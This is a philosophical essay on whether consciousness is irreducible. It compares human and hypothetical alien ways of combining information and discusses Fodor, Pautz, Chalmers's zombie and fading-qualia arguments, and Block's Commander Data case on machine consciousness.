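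If Block is right, consciousness might be timing done the way neurons do it, and few physically different things could have it. Consciousness would then do poorly on Fodor's test, while A could still pass. This would be awkward for anyone who hoped to show that consciousness is special because it is irreducible. But we could also describe the alien's mechanism more narrowly, as labelling with its particular molecules, and that property would do as poorly as consciousness. The two properties do equally well on the test as long as we describe them in equal detail.

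### How many are there?

According to Lee, each level of detail at which psychologists can analyse the brain has its own set of functional properties, defined in terms of one another. This suggests that a single brain has a great many of them. Suppose there are twenty details that we could include or leave out when we describe how the woman combines information, such as how fast the beat is, how many cells keep it, and how close together two signals have to arrive. There are then

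2²⁰ = 1,048,576

possible descriptions, each of which picks out a more or less specific way of combining information. Most would be useless. A description that gave the speed of the beat and nothing else might explain very little. But if only one in a thousand featured in an explanation worth giving, about a thousand properties would remain, and this is one capacity of one kind of brain. The figures are made up, and real details are rarely independent of one another, but they show how quickly the number can grow.

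A reductionist can accept that all thousand properties exist. Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, explains why with an analogy from Lewis, in which a grid of small lights, some on and some off, makes a picture of a face. The face is just a complicated pattern of lights. Once the lights are in place, the grid has this property and an enormous number of others without anything being added. The reductionist thinks that the physical world has complex properties in the same way, and that every higher-level property is one of them. So both sides can agree that higher-level properties are abundant, but they disagree about whether these properties are identical with physical ones.

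It is harder to say how many alien mechanisms there could be. Block suggests that nature allows only a few ways to build a thinker, which may mean that there are few alternatives to timing and labels. H would then have few equals of A's kind, but still many among the more and less detailed properties of the human brain.

### Properties that scientists study

An anti-reductionist might try to limit the number of irreducible properties by counting only those that appear in an actual science. Psychologists study humans and other animals and have never encountered the alien, so A would not count.

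This makes irreducibility depend on the history of research, which is hard to believe. Spiders were predators for hundreds of millions of years before there were any biologists, and if being a predator is irreducible, it was already irreducible then. Fodor, at least, can't accept the restriction, because he thinks the way the world is put together makes the special sciences necessary.

It would be more reasonable to count properties that would appear in some sufficiently developed science. But then A counts, because an alien psychology would be a science. It would cover what happens when labels run out, and it would not cover timing if the aliens had never met a human. By the stricter standard, alien philosophers would be entitled to conclude that A is irreducible and H is not. Each species would get the answer that favoured its own property, without learning anything about how the two compare.

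The restriction could also exclude the wrong property. According to Phillips's review of *Blockheads!*, the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine claims that scientists should abandon the concept of consciousness, though she notes that this need not cast doubt on the concept in other settings. If she is right, consciousness is presumably not H or anything else in a finished psychology. An anti-reductionist who counted only scientific properties would then have to leave out consciousness, while A might still count as a scientific property among the aliens.

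### Properties that nothing has

Armstrong held that a universal exists only if something has it in the past, present or future. On this view, if no creature ever combines information by labels, property A doesn't exist. We can describe a creature that would have it, but the description doesn't pick out anything.

This reduces the number of irreducible properties. It also makes the number depend on which creatures happen to exist, which Armstrong would have accepted, since he thought that discovering universals was a job for science. But it does little to set consciousness apart. If astronomers eventually found the aliens, A would turn out to exist and would meet every condition that H meets. If H had been set apart only because A did not exist, it would lose that distinction without any change in human brains.

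Even if humans are alone in the universe, Armstrong's principle allows many properties besides H. The woman who sees the cup has C as well as H, and she also has many properties that are more detailed than H. These all exist by Armstrong's standard because she has them. If multiple realization and good explanations are enough for irreducibility, then many of these properties are irreducible too.

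### A short list of natural properties

A more promising reply is that most of the properties that meet the conditions are not natural. Perhaps only a few higher-level properties mark real divisions in the world, as Armstrong may have thought. Someone who took this view could deny that irreducible properties are abundant and add that H is one of these few properties, while A is not.

It is difficult to find a reason for including H that is not also a reason for including A. Explanatory importance is not such a reason, because A explains about as much of what the alien does as H explains of what humans do. If naturalness is instead a basic fact, it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether H has it and A does not.

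Neuroscience might offer a way to find out. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block asks whether there can be experience inside what Fodor called a module, a self-contained system that works out, say, the shapes of objects by a process the rest of the mind has no access to. We can't simply ask people, because they can report only what comes out of the module. Block proposes starting with cases in which people are completely confident about their experiences and we have no reason to doubt them. We would look for the "neural natural kinds" on which consciousness depends in those cases, and then check whether the same kinds occur inside modules.

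If this works, it could show that H, or something close to it, is a natural kind. It could not show that A isn't one, because every subject in the study is human, and failing to find A in humans is not evidence that A isn't a natural kind. Alien researchers could also use a version of Block's method. They would start from the cases in which information from their separate faculties was most clearly combined, look for what these cases had in common, and find A.

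Someone who believes in a short list of irreducible properties can therefore deny that they are abundant. But the comparison between H and A doesn't depend on abundance, and a list that could include one of them could probably include the other.

### Is the alien conscious after all?

We have so far supposed that consciousness is H. If it is C instead, the alien is conscious and no longer an example of a creature that has an analogue in place of consciousness. The view that consciousness is C is a version of superficialism, which Phillips defines as the view that consciousness is identical with a certain kind of folk functional organisation. Roughly, a creature is conscious if its states have the causes and effects that common sense associates with mental states, however its body brings this about.

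Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober's Copernican argument for alien consciousness, which Schwitzgebel says on The Splintered Mind is the one he favours, gives some support to a generous view of this kind. Since Copernicus, astronomers have been reluctant to assume that the Earth has a privileged position. Similarly, it would be suspiciously lucky if many species in the universe behaved in sophisticated ways and ours was one of the few with experience. This gives some reason to expect that aliens are conscious even if they have no neurons. But the argument concerns what is likely across many species, so a particular mechanism, such as labelling, might still be an exception. It also doesn't imply that consciousness is C, since consciousness could be less abstract than C and still be common.

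Brian McLaughlin, another contributor to *Blockheads!*, rejects superficialism, partly because of a thought experiment of Block's in which a billion people pass messages by two-way radio to control an artificial body. The system could match a person in all the ways that superficialists care about, yet McLaughlin thinks it would not be conscious. Phillips finds this inconclusive. He points out that people tend to "dehumanize" others when they concentrate on differences, so the system's strangeness may bias us against it. The same bias could affect our reactions to an alien full of chemical labels.

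Lee has a different objection. Everyone is confident that a newborn baby is conscious, although its states lack many of the causes and effects that an adult's have. Suppose that Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, matches an adult in broad outline but has a silicon brain. Lee considers a view on which Data and the baby each have something as significant as consciousness. A superficialist who infers from this that both are conscious has to find a property they share, and it may have to be so abstract that bumblebees and smartphones have it too. It is hard to believe that a smartphone is conscious, and if consciousness were that abstract, we might wonder why it was supposed to be important. Lee finds it more attractive to say that Data, the baby or both are not conscious, and that each resembles an adult in its own way.

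This is a good objection to a superficialist who wants to count every analogue of consciousness as consciousness. It is less effective against one who never agreed that Data and the baby both have something that significant. She could say only that Data is an impressive machine. The bumblebee is also a weaker example than the smartphone, since it isn't absurd to think that bees have experiences.

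But suppose that consciousness is C, and that this alien is conscious. We can then imagine another alien whose faculties do not combine their information. When its eyes favour going left and its nose favours going right, each makes a bid, and the stronger bid controls its legs. This alien lacks C. It has a different broad organisation, bidding, which could run on chemicals or circuits and would explain why the alien hesitates when two bids are equal. If bidding does for this alien roughly what combining information does for us, the same argument applies, with C in place of H and bidding in place of A. A superficialist can prevent this only by taking consciousness to be broad enough to include bidding as well, and each time she broadens it, she moves closer to the smartphone.

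It also wouldn't matter very much if she won the argument about the first alien. Lee thinks his unconscious observers would probably still not find what we share with the alien much more significant than what we don't. And C, H and A would all still meet the conditions for irreducibility, whichever of them is consciousness.

The alien could also be conscious if consciousness were a disjunctive property, something like "H or A". Lee reports that Block takes seriously the idea that Data might be conscious in this way, without sharing any natural property that makes both him and us conscious. Lee replies that if a category splits up like this, it is almost a matter of taste whether we say that the category exists or that only its parts do. He also thinks that words refer to unified kinds unless something about how we use them suggests otherwise, and nothing about our use of "conscious" seems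 to. An anti-reductionist has a further reason to avoid the idea, because Fodor denies that disjunctive properties like this are natural kinds. H and A could each be a kind in some science without consciousness being one.

David Papineau, whom Lee also discusses, thinks the word "consciousness" fits a surprisingly wide range of properties equally well. If C and H are both in that range, there may be no definite answer to whether the alien is conscious. But there could still be a definite answer to whether A meets the same conditions as H.

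### A dilemma

If H and A are irreducible for the same reasons, it matters a good deal which kind of irreducibility those reasons establish.

Suppose first that the irreducibility is of the lightweight kind. Then we can easily accept that A and the thousand other properties are irreducible, because none of them adds anything basic to the world. But for the same reason, irreducibility gives H no special standing. Being money is also irreducible in this sense, and perhaps being a mousetrap is too, so anyone who called consciousness a deep feature of reality because it was irreducible in this sense would have to say the same about these properties.

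Lightweight irreducibility does not make a property hard to explain. In 1958, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam wrote of "micro-reduction", which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Reduced* describes as completely explaining the properties of a complex object by the interactions of its parts. H and A could both be explained this way, just as being a mousetrap can, even if neither is identical with any physical property.

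Now suppose that H is irreducible in the heavyweight sense. Then H is basic and has no real definition. "Combining information by timing" is only a description that helps us locate H, just as "the liquid in lakes" helps us locate water. This view gives consciousness the standing that many people think it has, but Fodor's reasons do not support it. If they did, money and mousetraps would also be basic, which hardly anyone believes and Fodor never claimed. Someone who thinks that H is basic needs another reason, and must say whether that reason applies to A.

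Because of this difference, the argument does not show that the world is full of basic properties on a par with consciousness, even if irreducible properties are everywhere and consciousness is one of them. The usual terminology makes the difference easier to overlook. In *Making Sense of Emergence*, Kim counts emergentism as a form of what is now called nonreductive materialism, so the same label covers people who believe in new basic properties and people who only deny that money is a physical kind.

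Abundance is also much less plausible for heavyweight properties. If H is basic, something has to connect it with the physical arrangements that produce it. Some philosophers avoid dualism by saying that the physical facts ground the facts about H, meaning that H exists in virtue of them. Pautz points out that if this connection is a brute law, it complicates our theory of the world whether we call it a law of grounding or a law of nature. Accepting a thousand heavyweight properties might therefore mean accepting a thousand such laws, which lightweight properties don't need.

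Just after the Big Bang, when the universe was extremely simple, every property was presumably either fundamental or built out of fundamental ones. Pautz also asks when, if ever, this stopped being true. A reductionist answers that it never did. Someone who thinks that H is basic has to say that a new sort of property appeared at some point, perhaps with the first animals that combined information by timing. She then can't object to A on the ground that basic properties never appear late in the history of the universe.

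She can still object that we have no evidence that the alien's property is basic. She might say that people have some reason to think their own experience is basic, but nobody has a reason to think this about labels, and that if every basic property requires another law, we should not accept one without evidence. This is a sensible default, but Broad thought that we could discover laws of this kind only by observing cases, so the alien's property may be basic without our having any way to tell. A law that attaches a new basic property to timing and none to labels also seems somewhat arbitrary, since the two have such similar functions. A more general law that attached a different basic property to each method would be less arbitrary, but it is not obviously simpler, because it would have to specify which property goes with which method.

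She therefore needs a reason specific to consciousness for treating H as basic and A as ordinary. The most obvious candidate is that people know what their experiences are like, and no description of timing seems to capture this. Fodor does not appeal to anything like this when he argues that economics is irreducible.

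## Can consciousness be irreducible in a way its analogues are not?

Anyone who thinks consciousness is basic but the alien's labels are ordinary needs a reason that applies to consciousness but not to labels, money or predators. Chalmers tries to give one in *The Conscious Mind* by asking which facts follow from the physical facts.

### Wombats, umbrellas and zombies

Suppose a wombat has had two children. Chalmers thinks that nobody, not even God, could conceive of a world that matches ours in the position of every particle at every time but in which the wombat did not have two children. In his view, anyone who imagines all the particles has already imagined the wombat and its young.

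He supports this with a point about knowledge. Philosophers have long asked how we can know that other people or dogs have experiences, but nobody worries in the same way about whether other animals are alive or other countries have economies. All our evidence about life reaches us through physical things, such as light bouncing off a wombat. If the facts about life could vary while every physical fact stayed the same, we could not tell from this evidence which animals were alive.

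We can also see roughly how to deduce most facts from physics. A being that knew the position of every particle could tell that an upright animal with human ancestors was holding a folding device that kept raindrops off it, and conclude that a man was carrying an umbrella. It would need only a rough idea of an umbrella's structure and function, not an exact definition. Even economic prosperity consists of facts of this sort, such as how many people have jobs and how much they can buy. Chalmers counts the laws of physics among the physical facts, because facts about causes might not follow from the positions of particles alone.

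As with the umbrella, someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that the alien has property A, combining information by labels, and that a woman has property H, combining information by timing. But Chalmers thinks they could not deduce that she is conscious. We can coherently conceive of her zombie twin, which has the same particles in the same places but no experience, although we can't conceive of the childless wombat. If the zombie twin is also possible, even if only in a world with different laws, then the physical facts do not settle whether the woman is conscious, and consciousness is a basic addition to them.

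This changes the example by making consciousness a basic property that H brings with it under our laws, rather than H itself. The zombie argument also singles out consciousness, as the dualist needs, and applies to neither H nor A. Fodor's reasons could not single it out because they apply equally to H and A.

The controversial step is from what we can conceive to what is possible. Type-B physicalists accept that we can conceive of zombies but deny that zombies are possible. They point out that people could once coherently suppose that water was not H2O, although no possible world contains water that is not H2O. Chalmers replies in *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem* that someone who supposes this has a real possibility in mind, such as a planet whose lakes hold another liquid that looks and tastes the same. Her only mistake is to call that liquid water. Zombies are hard to explain away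 like this, because anything that feels like pain is pain, so a world in which nothing feels like pain is a world without pain. Type-B physicalists therefore have to say that we can coherently conceive of something that matches no possible world, however we describe it. Chalmers thinks there are no plausible examples of this outside the dispute about consciousness.

Chalmers and Frank Jackson have also argued that every truth follows from four things: the physical truths, the truths about experience, a statement that there is nothing else, and a statement of who one is and what time it is. If so, every truth that has nothing to do with experience follows from the other three alone. Type-B physicalists must then treat consciousness as an exception to a rule that holds everywhere else. Chalmers admits this is not a proof, but he thinks the exception is ad hoc unless they can explain it.

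### Is the exception only in our concepts?

Type-B physicalists usually attribute the apparent irreducibility of experience to our concept of it and not to the property itself. Our concept of an umbrella is largely a concept of what umbrellas do, so we can tell from a list of physical facts whether something is an umbrella. The philosopher of mind Joseph Levine suggests that the concept of consciousness is primitive, meaning it is not made of simpler concepts in this way, though the property is not basic.

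Chalmers replies that being primitive is not enough to explain the gap. Red and green may both be primitive concepts, yet anyone can work out that a patch that is red all over is not green. So Levine has to say what else separates our concept of pain from physical descriptions. Some philosophers have suggested that we pick out our experiences by a kind of inward pointing, much as we use the word "that". Chalmers objects that Jackson's Mary, after leaving her black and white room, could point inwardly at her new experience and still learn something when she discovered that this experience is what seeing red is like.

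If an explanation of this kind works, it should also work for the alien. The alien keeps track of its own states, so it may have a primitive concept of A, which it can apply without knowing anything about labels. Alien philosophers who thought of A in this way could not deduce from their biology that they had it, and might conclude that it was basic. They would be wrong, and dualists would be making the same mistake about consciousness.

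Lee has challenged a different part of Chalmers's case, the assumption that someone who has the concept of an experience thereby knows what that experience is. When a woman sees a red cup and hears a kettle, she has one total experience and the smaller experiences of the cup and the kettle. The total may derive from the smaller experiences, they may derive from it, or neither may derive from the other. As Chalmers reports the argument, Lee holds that the correct option is true in every possible world, but that nobody can discover by reflection which one it is. Consciousness would then have a hidden essence, as water does.

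Chalmers tentatively thinks that reflection favours the second answer, because our basic idea of consciousness is of what it is like to be a subject at a time, and this is the total experience. If he became convinced that reflection could not decide, he would conclude that experiences of both kinds are possible, so neither answer is a necessary truth. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the principle Lee is questioning, that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible. Lee's argument is also limited, because a fact about how experiences fit together might be hidden from us without being physical. The argument therefore gives us a reason to be less sure that zombies are possible, but no direct reason to think they are impossible.

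### Pautz's significance argument

Pautz has an argument for irreducibility that does not depend on whether we can deduce facts about experience from physics. Someone who hallucinates a tomato is conscious of redness and roundness, even though nothing red or round is in front of her. Pautz asks what relation she has to these qualities. Roundness is not a property of her brain state, so he thinks a reductionist has to explain the relation by appealing to her brain's links with the outside world. Fred Dretske's and Michael Tye's theories do this. They hold, roughly, that she is conscious of roundness because she is in a brain state that round things normally cause and that can influence her beliefs. In Pautz's terms, her brain state tracks roundness.

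Pautz then imagines a planet on which every object has a smaller one inside it. Black objects contain red ones, grey objects contain reddish-orange ones, and white objects contain green ones. A very fast chemical process makes the outer colour depend on the inner one. Martha has always lived there and has never seen inside anything. When she looks at a black rock, the black causes a state in her brain. The red inside also causes that state, because it causes the black.

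Reductionists will want to say that Martha is conscious of the black and not of the red. They therefore need a physical relation that her brain state has only to the black, which Pautz calls tracking-17. But her brain state also has a very similar relation, tracking-18, to the red. It involves one more causal step, so that a state tracks-18 a colour if it tracks-17 something that directly depends on that colour. The argument then runs:

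1. If being conscious of a colour is a physical relation, it is something like tracking-17.
2. Tracking-17, which Martha has to black, is nearly identical to tracking-18, which she has to red.
3. So if being conscious of a colour is a physical relation, Martha's relation to black is nearly identical to her relation to red.
4. But Martha is fully conscious of black and not conscious of red at all, so these relations are very different.
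5. So being conscious of a colour is not a physical relation.

To show how odd it would be to reject the fourth step, Pautz imagines someone who says she is in a state almost exactly like this morning's headache, but that nobody need worry because her new state is not an experience. Two things can be nearly identical even when the tiny difference between them has large effects. A key that is a fraction of a millimetre too wide won't open the lock, but it is still almost the same as the right key. Tracking-17 and tracking-18 don't even differ in their effects on Martha, since they involve the same brain state.

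Consciousness also gives people reasons. When Martha sees black, grey and white rocks side by side, she has a reason to believe that black is more like grey than white. If tracking-17 gives her this reason, then tracking-18 should give her a reason to believe that red is more like reddish-orange than green, even though she has never seen or heard of those colours. If tracking-18 gives her no reason, then a minute physical difference separates a relation that provides reasons from one that doesn't. In *The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, Pautz compares this with the view that a man has an enormous reason to be depressed if he has exactly 1,017 hairs left, but no such reason if he has 1,016.

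Finally, consciousness allows people to think about definite things. Suppose a child smells perfume and thinks "this is here". A chemical property of the vapour and a neural property of her brain both cause her thought. If a simple robot detected perfume like this, we could say that there was no fact about which property it represented. Pautz thinks we can't say this about the child, because she is plainly attending to one quality.

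In a related case, Pautz imagines a world where light consists of particles with mass, as in Newton's physics, instead of photons. Tomatoes there reflect these particles in the same proportions as our tomatoes reflect photons. If redness is a disposition to reflect photons, people in that world are conscious of some other quality that is not a colour and that we can't imagine. If redness is a disposition to reflect whatever plays the role of light, they see red. Pautz thinks there must be a fact about what their experience is like, but nothing in the physical description seems to determine it. Reductionists could settle every such case by insisting that being conscious of something is one exact physical relation, but they could give no reason why that relation qualifies and very similar relations do not.

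Pautz concludes that being conscious of something cannot be defined in physical terms. If so, this relation can differ from every other, and it isn't arbitrary that it gives reasons no other relation gives. He also thinks that beliefs by their nature respond to reasons, so the reasons that consciousness gives the child determine what she is thinking about.

In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz compares his position with G. E. Moore's view that goodness is basic but supervenes on natural facts in every possible world. Consciousness could likewise be basic and still supervene on the physical, so his position does not commit him to the possibility of zombies. It is close to heavyweight irreducibility, although Pautz distrusts the notion of naturalness and does not rely on it.

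### Why Lee and Pautz disagree

Lee and Pautz both think that if consciousness is physical, it is one of many very similar physical properties, and that nothing about its definition makes it stand out. Lee infers that consciousness does not stand out, whereas Pautz is certain that it does and infers that it is not physical.

Pautz could accept Lee's master argument, since it concludes only what follows if reductive materialism is true. They disagree about whether people can know, just by being conscious, that consciousness is very different from everything else. Lee denies this because he thinks introspection does not reveal the nature of a complex physical property. He can't use this against Pautz without assuming that consciousness is such a property. However, if someone has good independent reasons for that assumption, Pautz can't expect introspection to convince them otherwise. Pautz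 thinks those reasons are fairly weak. He takes the main one to be that reductive physicalism is the simplest theory on which every physical event has a physical cause, and he thinks simplicity matters less the more problems a theory has.

Pautz says in his talk that Lee questions whether we know that Martha's relation to black is so different from her relation to red. Pautz answers that we know similar things in other cases, for instance that nothing is very like a colour except another colour. The comparison is not entirely fair, because we can compare colours with sounds by experiencing both. Martha experiences black but has no experience of tracking-18, so introspection gives her only one of the two things she needs to compare. She knows that she isn't conscious of red, but it is less clear how she knows that her relation to red, whatever it is, does not closely resemble consciousness.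 This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument, because the rest depends on the step about similarity.

Pautz further objects that deflationary pluralism seems to imply that Martha has as much reason to believe things about red as about black. Lee compares different creatures, such as a human and an unconscious robot, but Martha is one person who has both relations. A pluralist could reply that reasons and beliefs have near-duplicates too. Martha has a single thought, "this is more like that", which is about black and grey by tracking-17 and about red and reddish-orange by tracking-18. In our sense of the words, she has a reason only for a belief about black and grey. In a slightly different sense, she has a "reason" for a "belief" about red and reddish-orange, but she has no additional thought about red. This reply makes the implication much less absurd. It also means that reasons,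 like consciousness, have equals, which Pautz would find no easier to accept.

Other reductionists are willing to accept indeterminacy. Papineau has treated indeterminacy about some major questions about consciousness as an interesting consequence of materialism. Pautz reports a suggestion from Cian Dorr that if we spell out the physical facts corresponding to each possible answer, we find nothing strange among them. Pautz replies that, even so, nothing would settle what someone's experience is like, and that this is absurd. He allows that there might be no exact moment when a baby's experiences begin. Indeterminacy about whether a creature has experiences is easier to accept than indeterminacy about whether a person is seeing red.

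A reductionist might also reject tracking theories. Block and Papineau think that the qualities we are aware of in experience are in the brain, in which case the red inside the rock is irrelevant. Pautz's own evidence gives this view some support. If one man's pain is twice as strong as another's, neurons in his somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and pain, fire about twice as fast, though the disturbance in his body may be much less than twice as great. Pautz takes this to show that experience depends on the brain and not on what the brain tracks, but someone could instead take it as a hint that pain is a kind of firing. Pautz would answer that a person who hallucinates a round thing is conscious of roundness, which is not a property of her neurons. So his case against this kind of reductionism depends largely on his claim that experience relates us to properties outside the brain.

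### Could the alien be conscious, or have something else that is basic?

Suppose that consciousness is basic. Whether the alien has it then depends on which physical systems it accompanies. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that it goes with functional organisation, whatever the material. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.)

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs. The resulting robot works exactly as she did, down to the role of each neuron. If the robot is not conscious, her experience either vanished when one particular chip went in, which would be strange, or faded gradually. If it faded, at some stage she looked at a bright red cup and experienced only a faint pink. She would still have insisted that the cup looked bright red, because the chips produce the same judgements as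 the neurons did. She would have been rational and attentive but wrong about nearly all of her experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the robot is conscious.

The dancing qualia argument is meant to show that the robot also has the same experiences as the woman. Suppose silicon circuits would make the cup look blue to her. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of part of her visual system, with a switch between the copy and the original. Whenever they flicked the switch, the cup's look would change between red and blue for her, but she would notice nothing, because her judgements would stay the same.

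Someone could resist both arguments by denying that we know our own experiences so well. Perhaps as the woman's experience fades, she also loses the ability to make real judgements about it and can only produce the same words. But if the arguments work, they show that a fine-grained functional duplicate of a conscious person is conscious under our laws of nature. As Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, this conclusion allows for worlds with other laws where such duplicates differ in experience, which is why Chalmers can also believe that zombies are possible. It also allows that only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, since the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the right organisation.

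Chalmers's argument gives us no reason to say either that Lee's alien is conscious or that it isn't. A chip that does a neuron's job keeps the neuron's timing, so the robot still has H. To make the woman like the alien, surgeons would have to replace timing with labels. This would change how she thinks, since she could then run out of labels. Her judgements would therefore change, but the argument requires them to stay fixed while her experience fades.

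If the alien is not conscious, it might still have a basic property of its own. Pautz considers a relation that is very similar to consciousness but is not a form of it and has no physical definition. He accepts that consciousness could be irreducible even if there were such a relation. But he thinks defenders of irreducibility can add that such a relation is impossible, just as nothing could be very like a colour without being a colour.

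This does not exclude all the rivals that matter. Nothing is very like a sound except another sound, but sounds are not inferior to colours. The alien might have a basic property that is unlike consciousness or anything else, but that gives the alien reasons and so determines what it is thinking about. Pautz's theory implies that a creature without experiences can't have definite thoughts only if nothing besides consciousness provides reasons in the right way.

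His dislike of arbitrariness also makes it awkward for him to deny the alien a comparable basic property. He rejects theories on which a tiny physical difference determines what someone is conscious of, and he expects scientists to find a profound physical difference between brain states that give rise to consciousness and those that do not. If timing and labels are as similar in importance as they seem, he should hesitate to say that a basic property accompanies only one of them. He could still say that real brains contain something much more special than timing.

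Dualists can respond more effectively by asking how anyone would know about the alien's basic property. Chalmers argues that external evidence gives us no reason to believe in anything that does not follow from the physical facts, and that we have reason to believe in consciousness only because we are directly aware of our own. If the alien is directly aware of its basic property in the same way, then there is presumably something it is like to have it, and the alien is conscious. If the alien is not directly aware of the property, then even the alien has no reason to believe in it, and the property lacks the feature that made consciousness seem exceptional.

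This is a good argument, but it assumes that there is always something it is like to have direct awareness. An unconscious being might have some other kind of direct knowledge, which we cannot imagine because we have never had it. Nobody has evidence that such beings exist, and a dualist can reasonably decline to believe in them. But by Chalmers's own standard, they would have no external evidence of human consciousness either, since everything they could observe in a human brain would follow from physics.

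## Which alien or artificial systems could have an analogue?

We can look for an analogue of consciousness from the outside, because a state counts as an analogue if it has roughly the right causes and effects. It is much harder to tell whether a system that has one is also conscious. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) argues that for some systems we have no idea what would settle whether they are conscious.

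### Commander Data

Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Data's inner states have the same causal relations as ours to each other, to what happens to him and to what he does, but only as far as common sense describes those relations. Everybody knows that pain makes people moan, so something in Data makes him moan when a door crushes his hand. But he need not follow the Weber–Fechner law, because far fewer people know about it. According to this law, the smallest difference a person can notice grows with the strength of the stimulus, so someone who can tell 100 grams from 105 may not be able to tell 1,000 grams from 1,005.

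Block adds two conditions about how Data works. First, the mechanisms behind his states share nothing with those in our brains except features that toasters also have, such as being made of molecules. Second, no part of Data that keeps him going is itself organised like a person. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* presents Data alongside Block's older case of a billion people with radios, who might match a person for about an hour. The second condition excludes such systems.

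Data therefore has an analogue of consciousness by definition, at least by an everyday standard. His organisation also gives us some reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks further discoveries could cancel a reason of this kind. Suppose the role of pain in another android is played by the same process that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, where it involves no experience. This would weaken the case for thinking the android is conscious, but it would not prove that the android feels nothing, since the process has different surroundings there. We can't discover anything like this about Data, because he shares no such processes with us, and Block denies that this difference is enough for a rational belief that he is unconscious.

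Block calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", meaning that we have no adequate ground for believing that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and we can't even describe what such a ground would be like. Block admits that he has no real argument for this and hopes readers will find it obvious. He also allows that someone may think of a test one day.

Two possible tests show what the difficulty is. A woman could connect her brain to Data's and find that she sees through his eyes. But if Data has no experience, her own brain might be supplying whatever his lacks. Or we could look for laws of human experience and check whether Data obeys them. One such law relates the intensity of a stimulus, *I*, to how intense people judge it to be, *S*:

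*S* = *kI*ⁿ

Here *k* is a constant and *n* depends on the sense in question. If *n* were 1/3 for brightness, a light would have to give off eight times as much energy to look twice as bright. The law also holds for how full people's mouths feel when stuffed with wads of paper.

If Data's states follow a rule other than the formula, this counts against his being conscious if the formula is a law of consciousness, but not if it only reflects how human nerves work. To find out which it is, we would want to examine a conscious being with no nerves, and we don't know whether Data is one. Block thinks every test of this sort will have the same problem, because a science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar brains.

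Block argues that the same effects can have different causes, so we can't conclude that Data is conscious just because he behaves as we do. He gives the example of two computers that perform the same computations, one with electric currents and the other with fluid in pipes. The fluid causes what the second computer does, but we shouldn't infer that there is fluid in the first.

### An awkward position for materialists

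Block thinks that materialists who take consciousness seriously are in an awkward position. They expect conscious creatures to have something physical in common. If Data is conscious, the two obvious candidates for what he shares with us are the disjunctive property of having either our mechanism or his, and the everyday functional role.

Block accepts that consciousness could turn out to be either of these, but he doesn't think we could ever have good reason to believe it. Scientists identify one thing with another when this helps to explain something. Water freezes by forming a lattice of molecules, whereas molten glass hardens without one. Two separate accounts explain these processes better than a single disjunctive one, so we treat them as different rather than defining "freezing" as doing either. A disjunctive account of what humans and Data share would be no more helpful.

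The only physical theory of consciousness that we could have reason to accept is therefore one based on a deep property that Data lacks. If materialists ever find such a theory, it will imply that he isn't conscious. But they still have to treat his consciousness as an open question, because they have no evidence that the other theories are false.

Brian McLaughlin thinks this is less of a problem. According to Block, he replies that other people's behaviour is evidence of consciousness only because it suggests that they are physically like us. We confidently attribute experiences to babies and to paralysed patients with Alzheimer's disease, who do little of what healthy adults do, because we know their bodies resemble ours. But a robot rabbit that behaves just like a real one gives us little reason to think it is conscious. McLaughlin says that once we learn what Data is made of, we should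 conclude that he isn't conscious.

McLaughlin's examples show that physical similarity can be enough for us to attribute consciousness without much functional similarity, but they don't show that it is necessary. If we learn that a defendant's alibi witness took a bribe, her testimony no longer supports the alibi, but this doesn't prove that he was at the scene. Similarly, finding silicon in Data's head may remove our reason for thinking he is conscious without giving us an equally good reason to deny it. Block adds that what humans and Data have in common could be consciousness itself, even if different materials produce it.

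He also points out that we often learn about mechanisms from behaviour. In the nineteenth century, people noticed that some colours look both red and yellow but none looks both red and green. From facts like these, researchers worked out that colour vision uses opposed pairs of signals before anyone had found the nerves responsible. If Data's reports about colours match ours, his visual system may well have a similar abstract structure. Matching reports would therefore be some evidence of a closer analogue, though not of experience.

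### How similar is similar enough?

Superficialism holds that a coarse functional role is enough for consciousness, which would make Data conscious. Lee objects that whatever Data shares with a newborn baby may also belong to a smartphone. His own view does not require such an abstract shared property, because he thinks that beings with analogues as significant as consciousness need not share any interesting property beyond having such an analogue.

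Block has a separate objection about explanation. Suppose psychologists discover that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain is just a state with the causes and effects everybody knows about, it may help explain why people in pain say "ouch", but it can't explain the change in pitch in the same way. It would be odd for the two effects to need different kinds of explanation merely because one was already common knowledge. A superficialist could avoid this problem by including every effect of pain in its role. But the detailed effects of Data's chips differ from those of our neurons, so he would no longer qualify.

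Both objections depend on how finely we describe a functional role, which philosophers call its grain. A system can match humans at one grain but not at another.

| Grain | What a system has to match | What would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Very coarse | Taking in information, storing some of it and acting on it | Adults, babies, Data, bees and smartphones |
| Everyday | The causes and effects of mental states that people know without research | Adults and Data, but not babies |
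| Experimental | These and the regularities that psychologists discover | Adults, and perhaps a robot that engineers designed with the regularities in mind |
| Neural | All of these and the detailed activity of neurons | Adults, and perhaps nothing without neurons |

It would be very difficult to build an artificial device that does everything a neuron does. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel summarise the reasons that Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Block have given. The length of a neuron's branches affects when its signals arrive, and a small difference in timing can have large effects later. Its membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond in different ways to different chemicals. Blood flow and the surrounding support cells also influence it, and many changes build up inside it without making it fire straight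 away. Probably only another neuron could do all of this. If so, surgeons could never gradually replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips, as Chalmers imagines in his fading qualia argument.

A defender of machine consciousness can say that most of these details don't matter, just as the colour of a clock's hands doesn't affect whether it keeps time. But we would need to know which details matter to consciousness. This brings back Block's problem, because the only creatures in which we can confidently study the question have neurons.

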